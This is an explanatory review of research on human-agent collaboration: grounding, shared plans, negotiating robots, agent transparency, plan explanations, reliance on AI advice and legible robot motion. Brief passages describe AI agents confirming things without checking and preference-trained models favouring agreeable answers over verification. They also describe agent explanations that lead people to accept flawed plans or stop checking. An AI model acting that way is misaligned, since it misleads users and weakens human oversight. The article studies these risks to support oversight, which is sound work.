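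The owner never says yes to the final time. Her request about the price list shows that she accepts it, since she would hardly have moved on if the hour were wrong. Clark and Brennan use moves like this to explain why conversations end, because if every "yes" needed another "yes" in return, the partners would never finish. The longer exchange also produced a better plan, because the owner noticed the awkward hour only when she saw it in London time.

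### What partners have to believe and intend

Agreeing on an hour is only part of agreeing on a plan. In 1986, Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner described conversation as a hierarchy of purposes, in which some purposes serve others and some must come before others. A remark's meaning depends on which purpose is in focus when someone makes it. "Make it noon instead" is clear while the owner and the assistant are settling the time of the call, but confusing once they have moved on to the price list.

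Grosz and Sidner later proposed a model called SharedPlans, which sets out what collaborators must believe and intend. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, revised it. In their version, a group has a collaborative plan when its members meet these conditions:

- They share a belief about how to do the task, although the method may still have gaps.
- Each of them intends that the whole task gets done.
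- Each of them intends that the others succeed in their parts.
- For each part, some member or subgroup has a plan.

The main example is a dinner in which Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know Dan's recipe, but both need to know the details of the dessert. They also have to avoid needing the same pan at the same time. The plan can be partial, as most real plans are at first. For example, Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs without yet choosing a recipe.

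The condition about other people's success was missing from the original model. Without it, Dan could take the only pan and still be doing his part faithfully. If he also intends Kate's appetiser to succeed, he has a reason to warn her. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) similarly argued in *On Acting Together* that members of a team must know and care about how the whole effort is going, and that this commitment predicts what they will need to tell one another.

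Grosz and Kraus offered their conditions as a specification for building agents and did not claim to describe everything people do. The conditions show that "Confirmed" left out a shared belief about when the call would happen, even though the owner and the assistant may both have wanted it to happen.

### Proposals and rejections in an office assistant

Ferguson and Allen, at the University of Rochester, built working software based on theories of joint intention. In an example from *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving* (2006), a user tells an office assistant that she wants to buy a projector for her class. The system considers three readings. She may be reporting a wish, in which case "OK" is a suitable reply. She may be describing something she is doing herself, in which case "Good luck with that" is suitable. Or she may be proposing that they buy it together. The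 system chooses this last reading when it can, because it is an assistant.

A proposal here means that the speaker wants something done and will commit to it if the hearer does too, so accepting it binds both sides. In Ferguson and Allen's 2005 design, only a task manager, separate from the part of the program that handles conversation, could commit the system. It accepted a suggestion and took on the commitment in a single operation. This prevents a common failure, in which an assistant agrees to something but never adds it to its list of tasks.

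Once they have a joint goal, the user and the system need to agree on a budget. The system works through these steps:

1. If both already believe in the same figure, it stops.
2. If it has already committed itself to a figure, it tells the user.
3. If it prefers a figure, it proposes it.
4. If it thinks the user prefers a figure, it checks that with her.
5. Otherwise it asks.

If the user answers "fifteen hundred dollars", the system treats this as another proposal. It can reject the proposal, for example by telling the user that only $1,000 is available. If it accepts, the budget becomes a mutual belief and the purchase can go ahead.

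The person and the agent don't have to decide in advance who leads the conversation. The agent speaks when its next step depends on an agreement they haven't reached. They also settle who does what as they talk, and either can raise the question again. If one of them knows it can't do its part, it has to tell the other.

The 2 PM problem can still arise in the first step of the procedure. The system can only look up what it treats as mutual, so an assistant that had stored "2 PM" as agreed would stop there unless its designers had listed the time zone as a separate item to settle. Ferguson and Allen implemented the functions that the projector example needs, but they reported no trial with users and called evaluating such systems an important area for further work.

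### A robot that negotiates the housework

In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a negotiating system called MICoBot on people. It runs on a wheeled robot with an arm and shares household tasks with a person sitting on a sofa. The steps and their order are fixed beforehand, but the robot and the person negotiate who does each step, and either can start the discussion.

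The robot compares the two of them by time. For its own work, it uses the expected duration of each step, which it learned from about 100 simulated attempts at each action. A failed attempt counts as the maximum time allowed, so a step the robot often gets wrong looks slow. For the person, it adds walking time to a language model's estimate of how long the step takes. It assumes that people succeed at whatever they agree to do. The cost of a step is then:

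- Robot does it: expected time
- Person does it: α × expected time ÷ p

α is how much more the person's time is worth than the robot's, and p is the estimated probability that the person will agree to help. Yu and colleagues set α at 10. The robot chooses the division of steps with the lowest total cost among those that respect what the person has asked for.

Some invented figures show how p affects the robot's choice. Suppose the robot needs 90 seconds to fetch a pair of scissors, succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise stops at a 300-second limit. Its cost is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 300 = 132. A person could fetch them in 10 seconds. If p is 0.8, the person's cost is 10 × 10 ÷ 0.8 = 125, so the robot asks for help. If p is 0.5, the person's cost rises to 200, so the robot fetches the scissors itself.

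A language model estimates p, the probability that the person will accept a request, from the sentiment of the conversation so far. In one trial, p fell to 0.05 after two refusals. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person accepted the next two requests, and p rose to 0.8. Even a "thank you" raised it. Across 33 estimates from six trials, p differed by 0.11 on average from the share of requests the person had accepted so far. That share reflects only past behaviour, so p could be close to it and still be a poor guide to the person's next answer.

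Another language model, GPT-4o, turns what the person says into code that adds conditions to the calculation, such as that the person wants to do the pouring. The robot can then ask for help, propose splitting the work, accept or refuse a request, or explain that it can't do a step. If no way of dividing the work satisfies every request, the robot drops the most recent request and tells the person why.

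One conversation about a package went through most of these moves. The robot asked the person to open it with the scissors on the coffee table, and the person pointed out that there were no scissors there. The robot offered to fetch them. The person told it to fetch them and open the package too. The robot repeated its offer but said it couldn't open the package. The person agreed to open it if the robot brought the scissors, and both did their parts. The robot had been wrong about where the scissors were, and the two needed a repair, a counterproposal and a rejection with a reason before they agreed on a plan.

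Eighteen people took part, six on each of three tasks: opening a package and pouring it into a bowl, assembling a toy car, and packing a gift box. Each person did two trials in random order, one with MICoBot and one with a baseline in which a language model divided the work. The baseline had a list of the robot's skills but no information about how well the robot performed them.

With MICoBot, 78% of trials ended with the whole task complete, compared with 28% for the baseline. The difference was largest on the two longer tasks, where the baseline never succeeded. People did 40% of the steps with MICoBot and 18% with the baseline, yet 78% of them preferred MICoBot.

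| Average per trial | MICoBot | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's requests for help | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Share people accepted at first | 55% | 70% |
| Share people accepted after negotiation | 86% | 75% |
| Dialogues the robot opened | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Dialogues the person opened | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Shifts of initiative | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The rise from 55% to 86% happened within MICoBot's trials, as people who had first refused later agreed. It is not an advantage over the baseline, whose requests people accepted more readily at first.

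Yu and colleagues credit mixed-initiative dialogue for much of MICoBot's success, but the baseline also lacked information about its own limits. In the gift-box task, the baseline tried four times to put on the lid and twice to cut the tape, though the robot could do neither. An agent without that information won't ask for the help it needs, however well it negotiates.

Yu and colleagues' simulations make the causes easier to separate. The team ran each version of the system 80 times on the package task, with a language model playing people who varied in how helpful they were.

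| Version | Successes out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 51 |
| No estimate of willingness | 50 |
| Only the robot may open a dialogue | 46 |
| Robot discusses every small step separately | 38 |
| Only the person may open a dialogue | 4 |

The robot's freedom to ask for help made by far the largest difference. The estimate of willingness, the most elaborate part of the calculation, added one success but slightly reduced the share of steps that the simulated people did. Having the robot talk about "opening the package" rather than each movement involved mattered more than this estimate. That fits Grosz and Sidner's view that people follow a conversation by its purposes.

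The fixed plan limits what MICoBot can understand. While packing the gift, one person said the tissue paper was squashed and offered to fix it if the robot would hold the toy car. The plan had no step for this. The robot apologised for being unable to put on the lid and asked for help with that. When the person asked to fix the paper first, the robot said it was delighted that they would help and moved on to the ribbons. The person gave up and went along. By Clark and Brennan's standard, each reply was clear evidence that the robot had misunderstood, but only the person could detect this.

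### Talking when partners can't see each other

MICoBot and its partner could see each other's work across a coffee table. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026) studies partners who can't see each other's work. Both partners are software agents playing cooks in a version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen, in which new orders arrive during play.

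Each agent assigns a probability to every possible division of the tasks and updates these probabilities from what its partner does and says. It speaks when the probabilities are too evenly spread. The measure is Shannon entropy, which is zero when one division is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The agent announces which task it thinks each of them is doing whenever

−Σ P ln P ≥ ε ln N

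where P is the probability of each division, N is the number of divisions, and ε is a threshold between 0 and 1. With two possible divisions and ε at 0.5, an agent at 50–50 speaks, because its entropy is at the maximum. At 90–10 the entropy is 47% of the maximum, and it stays silent.

When both agents could see the whole kitchen, talking made little difference, because each could work out the other's task by watching. When part of the kitchen was hidden, agents that didn't talk took 58.5% longer on average. These results come from two kitchen layouts, with six runs of each set-up. Sending messages carried no penalty, and the agents couldn't ask questions, negotiate or clear up a misunderstanding.

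An entropy rule can also miss confident mistakes, because it prompts an agent only when the agent's uncertainty is high. The assistant that booked 2 PM in London, for example, had low uncertainty about the time. Groholski and colleagues mention the related weakness that the trigger may not reflect what the partner already knows.

### Do language-model agents skip grounding?

İnan and colleagues argue that confident misunderstandings of this kind follow from how developers build agents. In what they call the interface view, an agent plans in private and uses language to receive instructions and report results. They want dialogue to be part of the planning. Goals that people state in ordinary language are ambiguous, and an agent can't remove all the ambiguity before it starts, so it has to keep settling the plan with its partner as it works.

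One of their examples is ReAct, a common design in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. The model can see from the results of its actions whether a command worked, but not whether it has understood the user, so an early misreading can spread through every later step. İnan and colleagues say that training on people's preferences is also to blame, because they think it rewards agreeable answers over checking. When an agent books the wrong flight, they want evaluators to check both whether it used the booking tool correctly and whether it verified its interpretation first.

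They recommend that agents keep two records, one of their private beliefs and one of what both partners have accepted. Something would enter the shared record only after one partner had presented it and the other had accepted it. The context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, contains the whole conversation but doesn't separate what someone mentioned from what both partners agreed on. With two records, the assistant would have kept "2 PM in London" only in its private record, as an assumption.

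İnan and colleagues offer a conceptual argument without experiments. The figure they cite on how poorly GPT-4 resolves ambiguity is from 2023, so it doesn't show how today's agents behave. The MICoBot baseline seldom asked for help and took on requests it couldn't fulfil, which fits their account. But it lacked information about its own abilities, and asking for help with a lid is different from asking what someone meant.

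A fair test would mix ambiguous requests with clear ones. It would count unnecessary questions as well as questions the agent should have asked but didn't, since an agent that always asked would never miss an ambiguity. It would also separate ambiguities that only the user can resolve from those the agent could resolve by looking up the answer. For example, if the owner's calendar contains a flight to New York, the assistant should check the calendar before asking her.

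The usual objection to asking more questions is that they use up people's time and patience, and Clark and Brennan's theory supports it. They hold that partners try to minimise their joint effort, from the moment one presents something to the moment both accept it. One person has to compose a question, the other has to read and understand it, and delays and changes of speaker add effort for both. A doubt that takes two seconds to clear up face to face can take hours by email, where the reader also has to remember what the question is about. People often say something imprecise and fix it if necessary because that is less work than getting it right first time.

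İnan and colleagues accept this. They describe ambiguity as a resource when misunderstandings are easy to repair, and they want agents to treat a clarifying question as one possible action with a measurable utility, much as Horvitz did. The disagreement is then about how often misunderstandings are likely to happen and how much harm they would do.

The assistant can also ground the plan with a statement instead of a question, such as "Booked for 2 PM in London, 9 AM in New York." The owner can check that at a glance and needs to answer only if it is wrong. Her silence is weak evidence that she agrees, because she may not have read the message, but that is acceptable while the assistant can still move the call. Before buying her a non-refundable ticket to attend in person, the assistant should wait for her answer.

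## How much of its plan should an agent disclose?

An assistant that writes "Booked for 2 PM in London, 9 AM in New York" tells its owner what it has done. It could also explain why it chose that hour, or say how likely the supplier is to ask for a different one. Each addition makes the message take longer to read, and in some experiments additions made people's decisions worse. Most of those experiments come from military research in which an operator supervises unmanned vehicles and a software agent recommends plans for them.

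### From a pilot's awareness to an agent's disclosure

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening around them and what it means for their task. In Mica Endsley's 1995 theory, it has three levels: perceiving the things that matter, understanding them, and projecting what they will do next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) illustrates the theory with a military pilot who notices three enemy aircraft flying close together, works out what their positions suggest about their objective, and predicts whether they will attack. Each level builds on the one before, so a pilot who overlooks one of the aircraft may well misjudge the objective.

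*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. That doesn't prove that raising awareness raises performance, because skilled people may have more of both.

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory used Endsley's levels to sort what an agent should tell its operator, and called the result the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) also uses three levels, but assigns goals and planned actions to different levels.

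| Transparency level | In the SAT model | In Li and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Present state | Status, current goal, intentions and proposed actions | Status and sensor readings |
| 2. Reasoning | Constraints, risks and trade-offs behind the decision | Goals, constraints and decision logic |
| 3. Forecast | Predicted outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | Planned actions and predicted outcomes |

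Under SAT, a screen that shows only the recommended plan is already at level 1, so operators in the "low transparency" condition still know what the agent intends. The experiments mostly test whether reasons and forecasts are worth adding to a stated plan, and don't test whether the agent should state its plan at all.

A higher level does not guarantee more awareness either, since an agent can display a forecast that nobody reads. Chen and colleagues also thought an operator could sometimes do without one of the levels. In an emergency, the proposed action and its likely outcome might be enough, without the reasoning.

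### Nine messages from one robot

Li and colleagues combine the three transparency levels with three levels of detail, and their third dimension is modality. Operational detail covers the next action, tactical detail covers a short sequence of actions, and strategic detail covers the wider goals. The table gives an example of each of the nine combinations for an invented robot that delivers parcels inside an office building.

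| Detail | Present state | Reasoning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational: the next movement | I have stopped at the east corridor | I stopped because scaffolding is in the way | I'm about to reverse and turn left |
| Tactical: this delivery | I have the lab's parcel and am heading west | I'm going west because the east corridor is blocked and I can't use the lift | I'll reach the lab in five minutes |
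| Strategic: the day's work | I have delivered four of today's ten parcels | I take chilled parcels first because they spoil | I expect to finish by four o'clock |

No one needs to know everything about a delivery robot's plan. Someone walking behind the robot needs to know that it is about to reverse. The lab technician wants the arrival time, and the office manager may want to know when the day's deliveries will be finished. If the manager sees the robot set off in what seems like the wrong direction, she will also want to know the reason for the detour.

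Li and colleagues recommend that an agent share more of its reasoning and forecasts when a task is unfamiliar or still at the planning stage. While the agent carries out the plan, they recommend short messages about its state, because extra information can impair performance when time is tight. They also suggest delaying forecasts until the person has a quiet moment. That suits the message about finishing by four o'clock, but not the warning about reversing, which is also a forecast and is useless after the robot has moved.

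The grid's cells are sometimes hard to tell apart. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, a robot helping with drilling makes a worker's wearable device vibrate when the robot is ready for the next phase. Li and colleagues class the vibration as level 2 because it reveals the robot's understanding of the joint task, but the worker could equally take it as a report of the robot's current state. The grid is therefore most useful as a checklist of messages a designer may have forgotten. Li and colleagues illustrate it with scenarios but don't measure whether it leads to better designs.

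### The smallest correction that makes a plan look sensible

The robot explains its detour by mentioning a corridor and a lift, and leaves out the battery level, the weight of the parcel and everything else it has on record. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed a way for an agent to choose what to mention. Earlier planning systems had justified a plan using their own model of the task, which covers the possible actions, the cost of each action and the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues called this a soliloquy. A person with a different model can follow every step of the justification and still think the plan is foolish.

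In model reconciliation, an agent explains its plan by correcting the person's model. The plan is optimal in the agent's model, R, but not in the person's idea of that model, H. An explanation is a set of corrections, E, that makes the plan optimal in H + E as well. The agent looks for the smallest such set.

Suppose the office manager knows of three routes to the lab. The east corridor takes two minutes, the lift and an upstairs walkway take three, and the west corridor takes five. She is wrong about three things: builders have blocked the east corridor, the robot can't operate the lift, and its battery is at 60% when she thinks it is at 90%. The robot tests sets of possible corrections, starting with the smallest.

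| What the robot tells her | Best route in her updated model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | East corridor, 2 minutes |
| The east corridor is blocked | Lift, 3 minutes |
| The robot can't use the lift | East corridor, 2 minutes |
| The battery is at 60% | East corridor, 2 minutes |
| The east corridor is blocked and the robot can't use the lift | West corridor, 5 minutes |

No single correction is enough. If the robot mentioned only the scaffolding in the corridor, the manager would wonder why it hadn't taken the lift. Both pairs that include the battery also fail, so the smallest explanation is the corridor and the lift together. Three differences give eight possible sets to test, but twenty give more than a million, so the agent needs an efficient search.

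Sometimes several explanations are equally good. If the upstairs walkway also has a step that the robot can't climb, the robot could mention the step instead of the lift. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that people value theoretically equivalent explanations differently. The manager might prefer to hear about the lift because the lift affects deliveries to every floor.

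An agent can also avoid having to explain its plan by choosing one the person already expects. Researchers call this an explicable plan, and *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes it as reasonable in the human's model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) scores a plan's explicability by how far it is from the plans the person expects.

With the east corridor blocked, the robot can't carry out the expected plan. But suppose the corridor is only crowded, so the trip takes six minutes instead of two. The robot could still go east, which surprises nobody but takes one minute longer than going west, or it could go west and explain why. For a single parcel, the explanation may not be worth the manager's attention. But if the corridor will be crowded all week and the robot makes ten such trips a day, one explanation saves ten minutes a day.

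Model reconciliation requires the agent to have a good idea of what the person believes. It also corrects the wrong party if the agent is mistaken. If the builders took the scaffolding down an hour ago and the robot doesn't know, its explanation would still satisfy the definition, but it would persuade the manager to accept a pointless detour, so she needs a way to dispute it.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* describes a method in which a person asks a contrastive question about a plan, such as a manager asking why the robot isn't using the east corridor. The planner treats the question as an extra constraint and tries to find a plan that satisfies it. Here it would report that it can't find one because of scaffolding, and the manager could reply that the scaffolding has gone.

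### What operators do with an agent's reasons

An explanation that makes a plan look sensible is helpful only if the plan is sensible. To test whether people can tell sensible plans from bad ones, researchers give them an agent that is sometimes wrong and count how often they accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. Doing both is called appropriate reliance, and accepting bad advice is called overreliance.

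In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as a commander's intent or an intelligence report.

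At the lowest level, the agent displayed only its plans. The middle level added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and coverage of each vehicle, in a text box and a diagram. The highest level added what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect speed. The first two columns of figures follow Bhaskara's account of the results. The last column is calculated from them, given that each set had five right and three wrong recommendations.

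| What the agent displayed | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

When the agent showed only its plans, operators did little better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have been right in 62.5% of missions. When it also gave its reasons, they accepted more of the right recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones. Adding information about its uncertainty helped them reject still more wrong recommendations but barely changed how often they accepted right ones. Operators didn't take longer to decide or report a heavier workload when the agent disclosed more.

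More information had a different effect in a convoy experiment. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked 60 people to guide three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages from their commander. Over three missions, an agent suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Twenty participants saw only the suggestion. Another 20 also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and the remaining 20 saw the suggestion, the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

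| Average per person | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust score | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Usability score | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.8 |

When the agent gave no reason for its suggestions, participants accepted more than half of the wrong ones. When it gave a reason, they accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions and did not reject significantly more of the right ones. The commander's messages sometimes showed that a change of route was unnecessary, and participants who knew the agent's reason probably found it easier to spot the conflict.

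Adding the age of the report undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues thought it made the message ambiguous. The operators had no rule for deciding whether an hour-old report of fog still mattered, and when unsure they tended to go along with the agent. We can't tell from the experiment whether any extra line would have had the same effect, or only an ambiguous one.

The participants who caught the most wrong suggestions also gave the agent its lowest scores for trust and usability. A company choosing among these three designs by user preference would probably have rejected the one that helped users most. The roadmap's milestone of explanations that "measurably raise trust" would also have counted against that design.

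In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave operators information about the alternative route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on how often the operators accepted wrong suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more. This suggests that reasons help less when people can already compare the options directly.

Researchers have tested forecasts less. In a 2016 study by Selkowitz and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, participants monitored a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. The simulation paused at obstacles so that participants could answer questions about the robot's status, its reasoning and what would happen next. Those who saw predicted outcomes as well as reasons scored higher on the questions about reasoning and outcomes than those who saw only the reasons. When the display also showed the robot's uncertainty, using partly transparent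 symbols, the advantage was no longer significant.

The apparent conflict with Mercado and colleagues' results may arise because the two studies showed uncertainty differently and measured different things. A note about fog can help someone choose between two plans, but a faded symbol on a crowded map may only make it harder to predict what the robot will do.

### Why the reviews disagree

Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including these, and found that disclosing the agent's reasons usually improved performance, but adding further detail didn't reliably do so. Workload didn't change in the three studies that measured it. Effects on trust varied. Mercado and colleagues found that people trusted the agent's decisions more only when it disclosed its uncertainty. In Selkowitz and colleagues' study, trust rose when the robot disclosed predicted outcomes, but the increase faded when it also disclosed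 its uncertainty.

A larger collection of studies gives a less favourable picture. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) found 46 experiments that met the criteria for a meta-analysis, 30 of which measured task performance. Many weren't comparable, because "transparency" could mean anything from a status light to a full list of decision rules. One analysis combined ten comparable studies, but Rajabiyazdi writes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that the analysis can't support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average.

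Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students used a decision aid to judge the condition of parts of a hydraulic system. The aid showed how heavily it had weighted each measurement, the rules it had followed, or both. None of these displays had a detectable effect on performance, reliance, trust or workload. With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

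Rajabiyazdi did not find an average benefit across ten studies, but this doesn't prove that there is none, and Rajabiyazdi hadn't yet checked whether unfavourable results were missing from the published record. Other reviews have concluded that transparency can improve people's use of automated advice without slowing them down. One reason for the disagreement is that an average over "more transparency" combines helpful and harmful effects. In Wright and colleagues' study, one extra line helped and the next one did harm.

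### When more disclosure means more agreement

People may accept more right advice because they have become better at telling it from wrong advice, or because they agree more often with all advice. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, measures these separately, as sensitivity and bias. Greater sensitivity leads people to accept more right advice and reject more wrong advice, while a greater bias towards agreement leads them to accept more of both.

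*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. They compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect them. A program recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, it showed only the weight given to each factor. In the other half, it also showed its calculations, including which conditions, such as rain, were factored in.

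The fuller display increased both sensitivity and bias. The students accepted more of the right recommendations but did not reject more of the wrong ones. They also decided faster, trusted the program more and found the work easier.

The students could have caught the errors. When the program overlooked the rain, its chart lacked the rain symbol that was plainly visible on the map. When the program miscalculated an effect, the screen showed the wrong number. Many students probably assumed that a calculation was correct because the program displayed it, and so didn't check it against the map.

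*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) measured how much participants checked an automated agent's recommendations. They could verify a recommendation with a calculator, but doing so reduced their payment. When the agent disclosed more, participants used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. When more money depended on a decision, they checked more and rejected more of the wrong recommendations.

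People may defer to an AI even when it gives no explanation. The Houston Herald reported on two experiments in which people identified targets and then received advice from an AI whose advice was random. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58.3% of the time in one experiment and 67.3% in the other. About 70% of their first answers were correct, but only about 50% of their final ones. Those who changed their minds were no more confident afterwards, so many of them seem to have deferred without being convinced.

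None of these experiments isolates the effect of fluent writing. The agents used icons, charts and short phrases, whereas an assistant based on a language model can write a page of well-organised reasons for any plan. If a chart can make people less likely to check the plan, persuasive writing may do so too.

### "Somewhat confident"

The missions in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also tested whether people would judge better if the program disclosed its confidence. For 67 of the students, each recommendation was labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The students learned in training that the first label meant a 90% chance of being right and the second a 60% chance. Both labels were accurate and appeared about equally often.

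When recommendations were labeled "somewhat confident", the students rejected more of the wrong ones, but they also rejected more of the right ones and took longer to decide. When the label was "highly confident", they accepted more of both. The labels changed how readily students accepted recommendations but didn't help them tell right ones from wrong ones, and students who saw labels did no better overall than those who didn't.

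A recommendation with a 60% chance of being right is still more likely to be right than the alternative. A student who couldn't judge a mission independently should therefore have accepted the advice under either label, which would have been right 75% of the time. A student who rejected everything marked "somewhat confident" would have been right in 40% of those missions and 90% of the other half, or 65% overall. Such a label can help only if it prompts people to examine the doubtful cases more carefully and they can find the errors.

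The same paper discusses an earlier experiment on airline safety in which stated confidence did help. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft, and displaying the aid's current confidence made them less likely to follow wrong advice. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Rejecting all low-confidence advice was therefore a good strategy, and pilots commonly said they had done so, although it meant rejecting some correct advice.

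Mercado and colleagues' agent was more specific, telling operators which part of the situation it was unsure about, such as the effect of fog on speed, and leaving them to judge how much that mattered. An overall confidence rating indicates how cautious to be, but naming the doubtful fact also shows people what to check, which may be why it helped operators reject wrong plans. The calendar assistant could do the same by writing "I've assumed you mean London time" instead of "I'm fairly confident about this booking".

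### Approving the plan of a software agent

Many software agents now show their user a plan and wait for approval before they start. Reviewing that plan is similar to the operators' task in the experiments, but harder. The operators chose between two plans in a task they had trained for, and in the 2024 study they learned after each mission whether they had chosen well. Someone who asks an agent to organise a trip may receive a plan with a dozen steps, and may not discover a mistake until reaching the airport.

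*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes a study of such agents built on large language models. The agent first writes a plan with numbered steps and sub-steps, and the user can rewrite steps or add new ones. The agent then works through the main steps one at a time, turning each into a single action with specific values filled in. The user can oversee this stage too.

The two stages catch different errors. Suppose the calendar assistant's plan for a trip to London is to find a morning flight, book it and add it to the calendar. The owner approves the plan because no step is missing and the order is right. The assistant then prepares to book a flight for the 14th, when the call with the supplier is on the 13th. The plan didn't include a date, so she couldn't have caught the mistake by reading it. She has to see the booking itself, with its date and price, before the assistant pays.

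The operator experiments give some reason to doubt that a more detailed plan would solve this. Detail can reassure people so much that they stop checking, as it did for Loft and colleagues' participants. Telling users in advance what the agent takes into account may help more. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested this in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, using a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea. Participants followed the decision aid's advice more often and performed better if their instructions explained which features of the situation the aid used. An owner who knows that the assistant doesn't look at visa requirements can check them herself.

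An agent can also let people choose how much they see. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this with operators of unmanned vehicles, partly because a permanently detailed display can increase people's tendency to agree with the agent. When planning a trip, the assistant could show three lines by default and the reasoning behind any of them on request.

Having a person approve an agent's plans doesn't guarantee a better result than the agent would achieve alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI did no better on average than the better of the two alone. The paper argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic because it doesn't sufficiently account for whether people had a chance to learn. People are unlikely to learn much from approval screens, which seldom show afterwards which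 approvals were mistakes.

Approval rates are also a poor measure of how carefully people read. Suppose an agent produces 100 plans and five contain a serious error. A user who approves all of them unread makes the right decision 95 times. A user who reads every plan, catches four of the five errors and wrongly rejects ten good plans makes the right decision only 89 times.

The comparison changes once the two kinds of mistake have different weights, as in Horvitz's rule for deciding when to act. Suppose a wrongly approved plan is k times as harmful as a wrongly rejected one. The careless user's mistakes then add up to 5k, and the careful user's to k + 10. Ignoring the time it takes, reading is worthwhile when 5k is greater than k + 10, that is, when k is above 2.5. It may be lower than that for a reminder that the owner can delete, and is probably far higher for a non-refundable ticket.

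## How can speech, gesture, movement and graphics show intent?

The delivery robot explained its detour in a sentence, but people in the corridor could also have seen which way it turned. A robot's movement gives some evidence of its goal, and designers can plan the movement so that people can infer the goal sooner. They can also add graphics, gestures and speech, which can express much that movement can't but can also misrepresent what the robot will do.

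### Predictable and legible movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that researchers had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they already know the goal, and legible if it lets them work out the goal early. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for one of two cups that stand side by side. A straight reach is efficient and predictable, but a person who doesn't know which cup the robot is reaching for has to wait until the hand is nearly there to find out. A legible reach for the left-hand cup might swing out to the left, which looks odd to someone who knows the goal but rules out the other cup sooner.

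Their model assumes that observers expect a robot to keep its costs low. Let S be the starting point, Q the point the robot has reached, and G a possible goal. C is the cost of the path so far, and C* is the lowest possible cost of getting from one point to another. Then

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − C*(Q→G)) ÷ exp(−C*(S→G))

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. The observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal, then scales the results to add up to 100%. In effect, the formula compares the cost of reaching a goal through Q with the cost of going there directly, and makes the goal less probable the bigger the detour.

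For example, a robot starts at (0, 0) and has two equally likely goals, at (−1, 5) and (1, 5), with path length as the cost. It is going to the left one. Both goals are the same distance from the start, and the path so far is the same for either goal, so only the remaining distances distinguish them.

| Robot passes through | Distance left to left goal | Distance left to right goal | Probability of left goal | Length of whole route |
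|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.4, 2), on the straight path | 3.06 | 3.31 | 56% | 5.10 |
| (−1.5, 2), on an exaggerated path | 3.04 | 3.91 | 70% | 5.54 (9% longer) |
| (−4, 2), on a very exaggerated path | 4.24 | 5.83 | 83% | 8.71 (71% longer) |

The percentages depend on the unit used to measure distance. If the same distances were counted in tenths of a unit, the straight path would give the left goal 92% instead of 56%. The percentages are useful for comparing paths, but a designer has to test the paths with real observers to learn what they will think.

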